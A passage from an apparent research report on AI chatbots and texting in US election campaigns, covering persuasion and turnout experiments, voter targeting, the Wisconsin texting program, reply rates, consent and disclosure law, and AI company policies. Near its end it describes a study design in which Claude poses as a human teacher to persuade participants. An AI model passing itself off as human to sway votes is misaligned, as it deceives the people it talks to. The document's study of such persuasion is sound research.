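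Research with language models has mostly tested neutral chatbots that help voters understand their choices. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built one for three measures on California's November 2024 ballot, on the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties. They randomly gave 1,463 California voters either the chatbot or a digital version of the official voter guide, from which the chatbot drew its answers.

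BallotBot made it easier to find information. On questions whose answers were deep in the guide, people with the chatbot answered incorrectly 11 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people with the guide alone. The chatbot group also spent longer looking for answers to their own questions, and at the end of the survey 12 percent clicked through to information on another ballot measure, compared with 7 percent of the guide group. A week later, when neither group could consult its source, both did equally well on a quiz.

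BallotBot had no clear effect on turnout. People who used it were 0.7 points less likely to report voting on their assigned measure and 2.3 points less likely to report voting for president, but neither difference was statistically significant. The margin of error for the first estimate is about 4.5 points, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as Resistbot's.

Several features of the study also made an effect on turnout hard to detect. About 38 percent of participants didn't complete the survey after the election. Among those in the comparison group who did, 93 percent said they had voted for president. Ash and colleagues relied on these self-reports, which tend to overstate turnout. The comparison group had also received the official guide, so the experiment compared two sources of information rather than information with no information. Participants first used the chatbot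 almost four weeks before election day.

A second chatbot, based on nonpartisan data from the election website Ballotpedia, had more encouraging results. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Chatbot users reported a higher intention to vote than people who used their preferred source of election information. The chatbot users' policy preferences also matched their chosen candidates more closely, and they felt more positive about supporters of the opposing party. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) also reports these more positive feelings.

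An intention to vote is weaker evidence of turnout than a self-reported vote, which is itself weaker than an official record. People may say they will vote because it seems the right answer, or mean it and then not get around to it. The team behind the guide is now working with VoteMate, a nonprofit with an AI assistant that answers questions about a voter's actual ballot. The planned research focuses on whether the assistant gives people the knowledge to make informed decisions, and how it compares with other tools. That research wouldn't by itself show whether more people vote.

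The political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues tested a chatbot for young people who don't identify with a party. It asked about their priorities and explained where the parties stood, using party platforms, speeches and voter guides. In three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35, the chatbot improved knowledge of party positions by about 13 percentage points on issues participants cared about and about 4 points on others. But it had little effect on party preference or voting intention, Sevi told Macdonald (2026) of the University of Toronto. The preprint, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), also reports weaker effects on vote preferences than on knowledge. Sevi suggests that polarization may have discouraged young Americans from joining a side, and plans to repeat the research in Canada.

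These studies suggest that informing people does not reliably mobilize them. This fits the petition experiments, where facts about the issue were the least effective way to get signatures. But neutral guides, which are mainly meant to explain the choices, are a poor test of what a campaign's chatbot could do. A campaign can ask people directly for their vote, help them make a plan to vote and text them again on election day.

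### The missing turnout trial

No published trial appears to have used official voting records to measure how outreach by a language model affects turnout. This gap is surprising because turnout is much easier to measure than vote choice. Most academic research on AI and politics has focused on persuasion, which researchers can measure with only a survey. For example, Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters for an eight-week experiment in 2026, but they studied opinions on basic income and finished the final survey on October 1, a month before the midterms.

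Unpublished trials may exist, and academic trials from the 2026 midterms could take years to appear, as Vote.org's 2018 texting trial did.

A texting campaign could run such a trial at little extra cost by randomly assigning the people who reply either to a chatbot that helps them plan their vote or to one that only answers their question. If about half the people in each group voted, the standard error of the difference would be roughly

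1 / √(number of people who replied).

The Wisconsin campaign received just over 10,000 replies, which would give a standard error of 1 percentage point and a margin of error of about 2 points. That would be enough to detect an effect as large as the 4.1 points from Nickerson and Rogers's planning calls, but probably not Resistbot's 1.8 points. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 160,000 replies, or about 16 million texts at a 1 percent reply rate. Adjusting for people's past voting would lower the number of replies and texts needed, but several campaigns might still need to pool their results.

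## Whether tailoring and targeting by AI add anything

Campaigns can use what they know about voters to tailor a message to each recipient, or to target it by choosing who receives it. Language models have made tailoring very cheap, but in experiments it has added little to a good general message. Targeting matters more, particularly for mobilization, because campaigns can predict whom a voter supports much better than who is open to persuasion.

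### Tailored messages

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran an early test with 8,587 Americans. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves, such as age, religion, occupation and party, all of a kind that campaigns can find in voter databases. GPT-4 then wrote each person a message of about 200 words on one of four issues, such as sanctions on China. Some people received a message tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, and others received one tailored to the wrong attributes. A third group received a general message written without any information about the reader.

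The general messages moved opinion by 6.2 points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. The gap between the general and correctly tailored messages could be chance, but there was no sign that tailoring helped. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about the recipient worked no better than giving it one. On China sanctions, tailored messages did clearly worse than general ones, moving opinion by 7.3 points compared with 11.9.

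One possible reason is that the best argument for a policy is much the same for everybody. Another is that GPT-4 represented particular groups' beliefs inaccurately or reduced the groups to stereotypes. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree with their critics that the result doesn't rule out gains from tailoring. Their study tested one model with one set of instructions, and they think later models may do better.

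Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 3,681 people in May 2024, one on immigration and one on politics in the classroom. Tailored messages did about as well as a generic one, and the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of roughly 2 points. When a model summarized the main argument of each message in one sentence, the tailored and generic messages made largely the same arguments, though their wording differed. GPT-4 may have changed how it presented the argument without finding a better one for each reader.

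The *Science* experiments did find a small gain from personalization. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that it added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. In the simplest version, the chatbot received the participant's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation for it. In others, the researchers trained models on those answers plus nine facts about each person. No method added more than 1 point. But the ordinary conversations probably included some tailoring too, because even a chatbot that starts with no information can respond to what someone says.

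Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, reached a more worrying conclusion. They matched political ads to people's openness to experience, a personality trait that describes how much someone seeks out new experiences. British participants rated how persuasive ten ads seemed, and gave higher ratings to ads that suited their personality. The effect was less than half as large for ads that ChatGPT had rewritten as for real Facebook ads. With the older GPT-3, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

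These results conflict less than they seem. Simchon and colleagues compared well-matched ads with poorly matched ones, while the other experiments compared tailored messages with a strong general message. The second comparison is more useful because a campaign can always send the general message. If Hackenburg and Margetts had compared only correct and incorrect tailoring, tailoring would have appeared to add 1.7 points, although that gap could be chance. Comparisons with people have a similar problem. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but that result alone doesn't show how much the information helped.

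The studies also measured different things. Simchon and colleagues estimate that matching would persuade an additional 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw an ad. They simulated how many more people would rate the ad above the midpoint of a five-point scale. An ad can seem persuasive without changing anyone's opinion, so the figure is not an estimate of votes gained.

### What a small gain is worth

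Personalization's gain of 0.43 points on 8.5 makes a conversation about 5 percent more persuasive. If the Wisconsin campaign's 10,000 conversations had been as effective as those in the US presidential experiment, at 2.6 net votes per 100, they would have produced 260 net votes, and personalization would have added 13.

With a million conversations, the same 5 percent would be worth 1,300 net votes, which could decide a close election. But at Wisconsin's reply rate, a campaign would have to text about 110 million people to get that many conversations. The votes would also be spread over many districts or states, most of them without close races. If tailoring costs almost nothing, even a small gain is worth having, but only if the campaign's information about each voter is right.

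### Messages aimed at the wrong person

Sending voters a message meant for another group can lose a candidate more support than accurate targeting wins. Hersh and Schaffner (2013), in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, found that voters rarely preferred messages aimed at their group to general ones. Voters who received a message meant for another group penalized the candidate enough to cancel out the gains from targeting. The researchers showed four groups of voters messages from a fictional candidate (*Barack and Mitt, take note*, Yale Alumni Magazine). People may be more forgiving of a real candidate they already support.

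Research on charity appeals has had similar results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals personalized for a different kind of person than the recipient consistently raised less than generic ones. Correctly personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another.

As a rough illustration, suppose correct tailoring increases a message's effect by 0.43 points compared with a general message and wrong tailoring reduces it by 3.1 points, as in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment. Tailoring would then do more harm than good if the campaign were wrong about more than one voter in eight. Real mistakes would probably do less harm, because every fact that GPT-4 used for the wrongly tailored messages was false, whereas a campaign's record of a voter usually contains some correct information.

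Voters may also object to accurate tailoring. Simchon and colleagues cite research in which ads became less effective once people learned that the advertiser had used information about them without their consent. But when Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on personality-matched political ads in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, the matched ads kept a persuasive advantage.

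### How campaigns score voters

*Political Campaigns and Big Data* describes how analysts build the turnout and support scores that campaigns use to choose whom to contact. An analyst starts with the voter file and adds census data, each precinct's past results and up-to-date phone numbers. For a turnout score, the analyst can use the file's record of who voted in a past election to fit a statistical model that predicts voting from what was known before that election. The best predictor is whether the person voted in earlier elections. The analyst then applies the model to the current file to give everyone in it a score for the next election.

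To build a support score, a campaign asks a sample of voters whom they prefer, fits a model to their answers and uses it to predict everyone else's preference. A score of 50 means the campaign can't predict which side a voter is on. That voter may still have strong views, so people with middling scores aren't necessarily persuadable.

Neither score shows whether contact would make a difference. For that, campaigns use uplift models, which estimate how much contact changes each person's behavior. For turnout,

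uplift = chance of voting if contacted − chance of voting if not contacted.

A campaign can't observe the same person's chance of voting both with and without contact, so it needs to run an experiment in which it contacts a random half of a list. In one simple method, the analyst fits one model to the contacted half and another to the uncontacted half, uses both to predict each voter's chance of voting, and subtracts the second prediction from the first. The campaign then contacts the people with the largest differences.

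These invented figures for five groups of 1,000 supporters show why uplift and turnout scores lead to different choices:

| Past voting | Would vote without contact | Would vote with contact | Extra voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always votes | 950 | 952 | 2 |
| Usually votes | 750 | 754 | 4 |
| Votes about half the time | 500 | 508 | 8 |
| Seldom votes | 200 | 205 | 5 |
| Almost never votes | 30 | 31 | 1 |

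If a campaign contacted the top group, 952 of its 1,000 targets would vote, but 950 of them would have voted anyway. Contacting the middle group would add four times as many voters. Vote.org's texts fit this pattern, since they had no effect on people with a 70 to 80 percent predicted chance of voting. In a presidential election, many occasional voters turn out without help, so the largest gain would probably come from a group in a lower row.

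Researchers have tried several uplift methods on the 2006 Michigan experiment with social pressure letters. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) estimates how the effect of the harshest letter varied with people's voting history. *Denoised IPW-Lasso for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation in Randomized Experiments* (2025) uses three-quarters of the data to model who should get the letter and the rest to check the model. Such checks matter because uplift models can easily mistake noise for a pattern or miss a real effect. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) describes an analysis of a canvassing experiment in which a common method estimated almost no effect on most people, even though the average effect was clearly positive.

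Cheap contact makes uplift scores less valuable. Nickerson and Rogers give a hypothetical example of a persuasion campaign in a state with 8.5 million voters, where contact has an average effect of 2 points. The most responsive fifth of voters react three times as strongly as average, while the least responsive fifth turn against the candidate. If the campaign can contact only a fifth of the voters, it gains 102,000 votes by choosing the most responsive, 200 percent more than the 34,000 it would gain by choosing at random. If it can contact everyone, it gains 204,000 votes by leaving out the fifth who react badly, 20 percent more than the 170,000 it would gain without scores.

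If AI made contact nearly free, a campaign would need voter scores mainly to decide whom not to contact. When mobilizing, it would mostly avoid the opponent's supporters, whom an ordinary support score can identify. When persuading, it would avoid people who would react badly to the message, and finding them requires an uplift model.

### Supporters are easier to find than persuadable voters

A model can learn to recognize supporters because campaigns know many people's preferences from surveys, donations and volunteering. Campaigns have no such examples of persuadable people, because when a voter backs the candidate after a conversation, the campaign can't tell whether that voter would have done so anyway.

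Campaigns must instead compare the average effects on different groups, which takes far more data. The standard error of the average effect in an experiment with *n* people is again roughly 1/√*n*. If an analyst splits those people into two equal groups, such as women and men, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is roughly 2/√*n*. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself.

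To measure persuasion, an experiment's participants have to answer a survey. With 10,000 answers, the standard error of the difference between the effects on women and men is about 2 points, so the effects would have to differ by about 4 points to stand out from chance. That is roughly seven times the average effect of personal contact late in a general election. A turnout experiment doesn't need a survey, so it can include 300,000 people, which would reduce the standard error to less than 0.4 points.

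Persuasion has one advantage in that a campaign can test it in time to use the findings in the same race. Working America did this in 2016 by surveying people soon after trial conversations, although the evidence that this improved its results is mixed. Turnout records arrive only after the election, so they can help only with the next one.

Nickerson and Rogers also roughly estimated how many votes scores could have added for Barack Obama's campaign in Florida in 2012. Their upper estimate for persuasion was 17,000 more votes than with no targeting. For mobilization, they estimated 8,525 more votes than with targeting by precinct. But for the persuasion estimate, they assumed an average effect of 2 points and a score that can identify the people who would react badly. The mobilization estimate requires only a reasonably accurate support score and a 1-point effect on turnout, which is much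 closer to what campaigns can achieve.

### Replies as data

AI outreach gives campaigns a new source of information about voters. NPR reported in July 2026 that campaigns use texting bots to find out what each voter wants from a representative, then use the answers to shape later messages. CBS News reported that campaigns were experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

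Such information could be valuable because campaigns' most useful data usually comes from voters themselves. Nickerson and Rogers report that consumer data, such as magazine subscriptions and car purchases, is expensive, covers few people and adds almost nothing to predictions once a model includes past behavior. Canvassers have long recorded what voters tell them, but a language model can do this for thousands of conversations at once. If a voter writes that she likes the candidate but works late on Tuesdays, the model can record her as a likely supporter who may need help voting early. Even brief replies may be informative, since language models can infer political preferences from a single tweet, according to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024).

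Using replies to choose whom to mobilize may add many more net votes than using them to tailor arguments. Suppose the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin were evenly split between the candidates, and help with a voting plan raised their turnout by 4.1 points, as Nickerson and Rogers's planning calls did. Helping all of them would add 410 voters but no net votes. If the campaign could use the replies to identify a group of 5,000 people, 90 percent of them supporters, helping only that group would add 205 voters and 164 net votes. Personalized persuasion added 13 net votes in the earlier calculation. The advantage would be smaller if the campaign's support scores could already separate the two sides.

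A reply can also make tailoring safer. If a voter asks about property taxes, the campaign can address them without guessing the voter's concerns from age or religion, so the penalty Hersh and Schaffner found may not apply. But there appears to be no public test of how accurately campaign bots record voters' concerns, or of whether later messages based on those records work better.

Voters' reports about themselves can also be wrong, and Nickerson and Rogers note that scores can predict behavior better than those reports do. A campaign that stopped contacting everyone who texted "I'll be there" would lose some of the supporters who most needed a reminder.

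The larger limitation is that few people reply. More than 99 percent of the people texted in Wisconsin gave the campaign no new information about their views. An analyst could use the replies to improve predictions for everyone else, but people who chat with a campaign's bot may differ from those who ignore it, even when their age, party and voting record are the same. To check, the campaign would have to survey some of the people who didn't reply.

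## How campaigns use AI outreach and what the rules allow

Campaigns and vendors that spoke publicly about AI outreach in 2026 mostly described answering questions, learning what voters cared about and winning over the undecided. Few described a program to raise turnout. Most of this outreach was by text message, probably in part because US law requires a voter's consent for AI-voice calls to cellphones but rarely for texts.

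### How an AI texting program runs

A program starts with a list of phone numbers and approved material. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes the process at Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin program. Clients supply the candidate's biography, platform, policies and event details, which Convos uses to set up an AI agent.

The next step is the opening text, which Convos tells its clients to keep to a sentence, an introduction and a question, according to NPR. Eric Wilson, the Republican strategist, said a human sends it in almost all cases, but Campaigns & Elections reports that Convos's agent sends the "starter texts" itself. Vendors may work differently. Whether a human or an AI sends the text has had some legal importance, as explained below.

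If the voter replies, the model answers from the client's material. Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, told the Utah newspaper Deseret News that anyone who gets a text can write back to the same number for the rest of the campaign. The system stops texting people who ask it to, and Convos says the system can recognize such a request from context.

Finally, the campaign gets data back. According to Carroll, Convos tells its clients which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often.

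Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that his product differs from chatbots such as ChatGPT because it relies only on the client's data. However, campaign agents run on the same kind of language model as ChatGPT, according to CBS News. Restricting a model to the client's data should reduce false claims, but the model can still misstate that data.

### Earlier chatbots and AI callers

Campaigns used chatbots before language models were good enough to hold an open conversation. In Arizona's 2020 US Senate race, Mark Kelly's campaign ran one on Facebook Messenger and reported reaching more than 180,000 voters in its first month, according to VentureBeat's *How Mark Kelly used conversational AI to help win a Senate seat*. These bots were designed to identify a person's question and return a suitable answer.

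The first well-known AI caller was "Ashley", which phoned Pennsylvania voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat who ran for the US House in 2024 and lost in the primary. It called thousands of people in one weekend and adapted the conversation to each voter's profile, according to the Inquirer's *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI political campaign caller*. The head of Civox, which built Ashley, predicted that its daily calls would reach the tens of thousands by the end of the year. Ashley could speak more than 20 languages, and the campaign hoped to reach the district's many refugees, iNFOnews reported.

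India's 2024 general election involved AI calls on a far larger scale. Wired reported that Indian voters received more than 50 million calls with AI-cloned voices in the two months before voting began. Many used a politician's cloned voice to greet the voter by name. These calls are more like personalized recordings than conversations, and making a million costs little more than making a thousand.

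### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

The Wisconsin program is the best-documented case of AI texting in an American election. The race, decided on April 7, 2026, was for a ten-year term on the state supreme court. Chris Taylor, a judge and former Democratic legislator, ran against Maria Lazar, another judge, who presented herself as independent and attacked Taylor as an activist. A guest on PBS Wisconsin called the race "almost like an old-fashioned Supreme Court race" because Lazar's language was much milder than the conservative candidate's the year before.

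Joe Bachman, a co-founder of Defend Our Courts, told Wisconsin Public Radio that he turned to Convos after seeing that most residents were still unsure whom to support less than two months before the election. In Pennsylvania's 2025 supreme court election, his group had raised $5 million to support three justices, all of whom won.

Convos gave the assistant Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and the election details that voters asked about, according to Deseret News. The program ran for less than three weeks. The group itself reported the counts of more than 1.1 million recipients and just over 10,000 replies. How it identified the recipients as undecided is not public. Taylor's campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that it "can't control the activity of outside groups."

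Taylor won easily, but the win doesn't show whether the texts worked. There was no announced control group, and the margin was too large for 10,000 conversations to have decided the race. Even if every conversation had switched a vote, most of Taylor's lead would probably have remained.

An aggregator site reports a higher count of 21,316 conversations, at a cost of about $84,000. The origin of these figures is unconfirmed. They may come from a case study by Convos itself, so until someone traces them, the higher count is at best a vendor's claim. Both counts could be right if some people had more than one conversation, or if the higher one includes replies that the group left out.

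The program was clearly meant to persuade. The group chose people because they were undecided, and the text offered to discuss Taylor's record "before you head to the polls," which implies that the recipient will vote. The assistant could also answer questions about how to vote, but a list of undecided people is poorly suited to mobilization.

### How many people reply

Vendors describe much higher reply rates than Wisconsin's. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, told NPR that about 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every hundred texts.

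These figures are consistent if each person received several texts. At a reply rate of 5 to 10 percent, 20,000 to 30,000 conversations would require 200,000 to 600,000 recipients, each receiving about 4 to 12 texts. Alternatively, the 5 to 10 percent may include people who replied only to say "stop." It is unclear from Santalucia's figures which explanation is right.

The highest figure for replies comes from *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (September 2026), an opinion article by Convos co-founder Andrew Missey. He writes that the difficulty in messaging 100,000 people lies in "handling the 20,000 replies," not in sending the messages. At the reply rate his company's program achieved in Wisconsin, 100,000 messages would bring about 900 replies.

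| Figure | Contacted | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | 1.1 million people | 10,000 people | 0.9% of people |
| Untraced count, Wisconsin | 1.1 million people | 21,316 conversations | 1.9 per 100 people |
| Vector Political, totals | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8 to 1.2 per 100 texts |
| Vector Political, stated rate | Not given | Not given | 5% to 10% of people |
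| Missey's example | 100,000 people | 20,000 replies | 20 per 100 people |

By the earlier estimates, a persuasive chatbot would need a rate of 2 to 8 percent to match a plain reminder to vote. Wisconsin's rate is below that range. Vector Political's stated rate would be high enough on some of those estimates, but a campaign that needs a dozen texts to get one reply has to pay for all of them, and a reminder program could use the same money to reach more people.

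### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

AI texting grew quickly in 2026 but was still far less common than ordinary campaign texting. Carroll told NPR that Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and had about half that number by July. Josh Justice, chief executive of the texting company Peerly, expected every House and Senate campaign to send texts of some kind. Nobody seems to have counted how many campaigns used a language model to answer replies.

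Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the US House in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI," and he had drafted a proposal to block new data centers that lacked local support. His campaign still adopted AI texting, which he called probably its most complicated decision. Parsi said that he wanted people to feel "seen and listened to" and that the chatbot was another tool for doing this. It also let his campaign, which had few staff and little chance of winning, answer more voters than volunteers could.

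Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. Wilson suggested that two of the main complaints about AI, its environmental footprint and its effect on workers and unions, matter more in Democratic politics. Yet the two programs described in the most detail, in Wisconsin and West Virginia, were both on the Democratic side. The known cases may not be representative, because vendors say their clients dislike publicity. Some clients want to protect their methods, and Santalucia admitted that it is unclear how the public will react.

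Some of the sharpest critics work in political texting. Justice said that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, even with a disclaimer. Nathan Rifkin, co-chief executive of Scale to Win, which serves progressive groups, warned that a chatbot might give out false information or that someone might get it to produce "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. Both companies sell conventional texting tools, so they have a commercial reason to object, but the risk Rifkin describes is real because a campaign would have to answer for a screenshot of one bad reply, even if thousands of others were good.

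Jessica Alter, who co-founded Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. One voter in Cleveland said she received up to five political texts a day and could not tell who had sent them. Apple's filters make the problem worse for campaigns because they can keep texts from unknown senders out of the main inbox, and better answers to voters' replies don't help if voters never open the first text.

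### What campaigns used it for

Public accounts describe AI outreach as a tool for persuasion, listening, mobilization and fundraising. The clearest example, from Wisconsin, is of persuasion. Deseret News likewise describes Convos's aim as starting conversations that win support for the client's candidate.

Listening comes up at least as often. Parsi emphasized it, and Santalucia said that his firm was "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before." CBS News also reported that campaign agents tried to change minds only "in some cases." But listening is rarely an end in itself for a campaign, and vendors seldom make clear whether campaigns use the information for persuasion or turnout.

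There is less to report on mobilization. Alter said that texting can still help raise turnout and that generative AI might help. Deseret News reported that Zohran Mamdani used AI chatbots to organize volunteers and attract social media influencers in his campaign for mayor of New York. This is mobilization in the broad sense of getting supporters to act, but it isn't a turnout program. The volunteers may have gone on to do persuasion or turnout work.

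Missey advises campaigns to hold a conversation with people before asking them to donate, volunteer or take some other action. He argues that the request will then feel like "a natural next step instead of a cold ask," but gives no data. The experiments on petitions and donations make the idea plausible, but they don't show that a request works better after a few messages than at the start.

Campaigns' public statements give little sign of a shift toward mobilization, but this is only weak evidence against one. First, campaigns don't need a language model to remind people to vote, so a campaign could put most of its AI budget into persuasion while spending more overall on turnout. Second, NPR reported in July and CBS News four days before the election, too early to show how campaigns used these tools in the final days, when turnout work peaks. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of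 American Politics* warned that the most important uses in the 2026 midterms might not become known until 2027 or later, just as the Trump campaign's heavy reliance on digital advertising in 2016 became known only after that election.

Some experts expect AI to favor mobilization. The political scientist Michael Tesler argues that if AI improves microtargeting, the benefit should come "in terms of mobilization to get people out to vote," quoted in UC Irvine's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026). His argument is about choosing whom to contact, and the publicized texting programs offer little evidence about that.

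### Voice calls and the New Hampshire ruling

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. Political consultant Steve Kramer had commissioned the fake call, which tried to reduce turnout by urging Democrats to save their vote for November. In *Promise and Peril*, Jackson and Harper (2025) cite the call as an example of generative AI's risks to elections, which include automated voter suppression.

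On February 8, 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice." A caller who uses one therefore needs the called person's prior express consent, unless the call is an emergency or falls under an exemption, and must also state who is responsible for the call. The ruling did not make all AI voice calls illegal, though news reports often say it did. It applies both to a president's cloned voice and to an assistant like Ashley that discloses that it is a machine, but not to text messages.

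A campaign can make up to three artificial-voice calls to a home landline in any 30 days without consent, as long as people can opt out. But about three-quarters of American adults live in homes without a landline, so this exemption covers a shrinking and mostly older part of the electorate.

A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. At $500 each, 10,000 unlawful calls could cost a campaign $5 million, far more than it would save by replacing human callers.

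The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, for falsifying the caller ID. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges that included voter suppression.

The consent rule restricts persuasion more than mobilization. A donor or volunteer who gave the campaign a phone number may well have agreed to AI-voiced calls, while an undecided voter whose number came from a data vendor almost certainly hasn't. A campaign therefore takes less legal risk when it uses AI voices to rally existing supporters than when it uses them to win over strangers.

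### Text messages

The same 1991 law covers texts, which the FCC treats as calls, but its main restriction, a consent requirement, applies only when the sender uses an "autodialer." In the 2010s campaigns avoided the requirement with peer-to-peer texting, in which a volunteer or paid worker presses a button to send each message. One person can send thousands of texts this way. The FCC accepted the practice in 2020, ruling that a platform is not an autodialer if a person has to actively send each message.

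In 2021, the Supreme Court went further in *Facebook v. Duguid*, holding that an autodialer must be able to store or produce phone numbers with a random or sequential number generator. Most campaign software works from a list of known voters, so it generally falls outside the definition even if nobody presses a button. Campaigns may now use the human sender Wilson describes as much out of habit and caution as because of the law.

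| Contact by a campaign | Prior consent under federal law |
|---|---|
| AI voice call to a cellphone | Required |
| AI voice call to a home landline | Not required for up to three calls in 30 days |
| Live call to a cellphone, dialed by hand | Not required |
| Text from a true autodialer | Required |
| Text to a list of known voters | Generally not required |

In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts hearing private lawsuits don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A court could therefore disagree with the FCC about peer-to-peer texting, or about whether an AI voice counts as artificial under that law.

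In practice, mobile carriers restrict campaign texting more than federal law does. They make senders register, charge fees for each message and can block texts that break their rules, whether sent manually or automatically. The fees apply to the opening text, and AI does little to reduce the cost of that text. Carroll (2026), in *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not*, writes that 97 percent of Americans are reachable by text, but that doesn't mean they read the texts they receive.

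### Disclosure rules

According to NPR, campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. New Jersey may soon require campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters information about an election. California had already restricted undisclosed bots in 2019, but only those used online to deceive people in order to influence a purchase or a vote.

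Most other state laws on AI in campaigns concern political deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or audio. According to Deseret News, 29 states either ban these or require a label on them. Such laws usually wouldn't cover a chatbot that gave a slanted, text-only account of an opponent's record. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* adds that many of them apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, and often only to material intended to harm a candidate.

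No federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI use in their texts. The FCC proposed a disclosure rule in August 2024 that would have covered texts written by AI, but Deseret News reported in 2026 that there was still no federal regulation on AI transparency.

A disclosure adds almost nothing to the price of a text, but its effect on reach is less certain. Missey told Campaigns & Elections that some people are reluctant to talk to an AI, while others are more inclined to reply and have longer conversations when they know they are talking to one. He called this evidence anecdotal. The Wisconsin texts identified the sender as a virtual assistant, but without a comparison group that got no disclosure, we can't tell from the low reply rate whether it put people off. Campaigns could easily test this by randomly varying the opening text.

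### The European Union

The European Union restricts targeting much more than the United States does. Its regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires a label on each political ad and information about who paid for it. To target online political ads with personal data, a campaign needs each person's explicit consent for that purpose and must have collected the data directly from that person. It cannot use profiles based on sensitive data such as political opinions or religion, even with consent.

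The support scores that American campaigns use are predictions of people's political opinions, so they would be very hard to use for online ads in Europe. Combining a voter list with purchased consumer data would be no easier. The rules exempt messages that a party sends to its own members, former members and newsletter subscribers, provided that it doesn't use their personal data to select among them further. Like the American consent rule for AI voices, this exemption makes it easier to reach existing supporters than strangers, but a party that can't single out its less reliable voters loses much of the benefit of targeting. It is less clear how the regulation treats ordinary text messages, because its targeting rules cover only online advertising.

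A separate EU law, the AI Act, is set to require chatbots from August 2026 to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious. The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The high-risk category excludes tools that only help organize a campaign behind the scenes, so a persuasive chatbot would face more regulation than software that picks which doors to knock on. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

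### AI companies' policies

AI companies have their own rules on campaign use. In January 2024 OpenAI barred developers from building applications for political campaigning, and it suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Its October 2025 usage policies still prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, as well as efforts to discourage people from voting. In September 2025 Anthropic replaced its broad ban on campaign content with a narrower ban on uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or involve targeting voters.

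Under these policies, a campaign could ask Anthropic's model to draft a speech but might break the rules by having it choose which voters to text. A chatbot that answers voters' questions is harder to classify, especially if it adapts its answers to each voter's profile.

The companies can enforce such rules only if they know who is using their models. iNFOnews reported that Civox said it had built Ashley from more than 20 AI models but would not say whether any came from companies that forbid campaign use. A campaign can also run a model with freely downloadable weights on its own computers, where no AI company sees the conversations. Judging by the persuasion experiments, it might lose little persuasiveness.

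## What a vote costs when AI does the contacting

On plausible assumptions, a reminder text costs about $50 per net vote. An AI conversation with a stranger usually costs more per vote, because finding someone willing to talk costs far more than the conversation. No published trial appears to have measured the cost of a vote won by AI, so these estimates combine prices from some studies with effects from others.

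### Chatbots against campaign videos

The most detailed attempt to estimate the cost of AI persuasion is *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues, since published in the Journal of Experimental Political Science. It starts with two survey experiments that compare chatbots with videos.

In the first experiment, in December 2024, researchers asked 5,198 participants whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state tuition at state colleges. Some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing undocumented students who excelled at school but couldn't afford college. The researchers chose this video because it had been very persuasive in earlier research. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose instructions drew on earlier research into persuasive conversations and limited each reply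 to 60 words. The model introduced itself as an AI in half of the chats and posed as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, in the other half. A placebo group watched an unrelated video.

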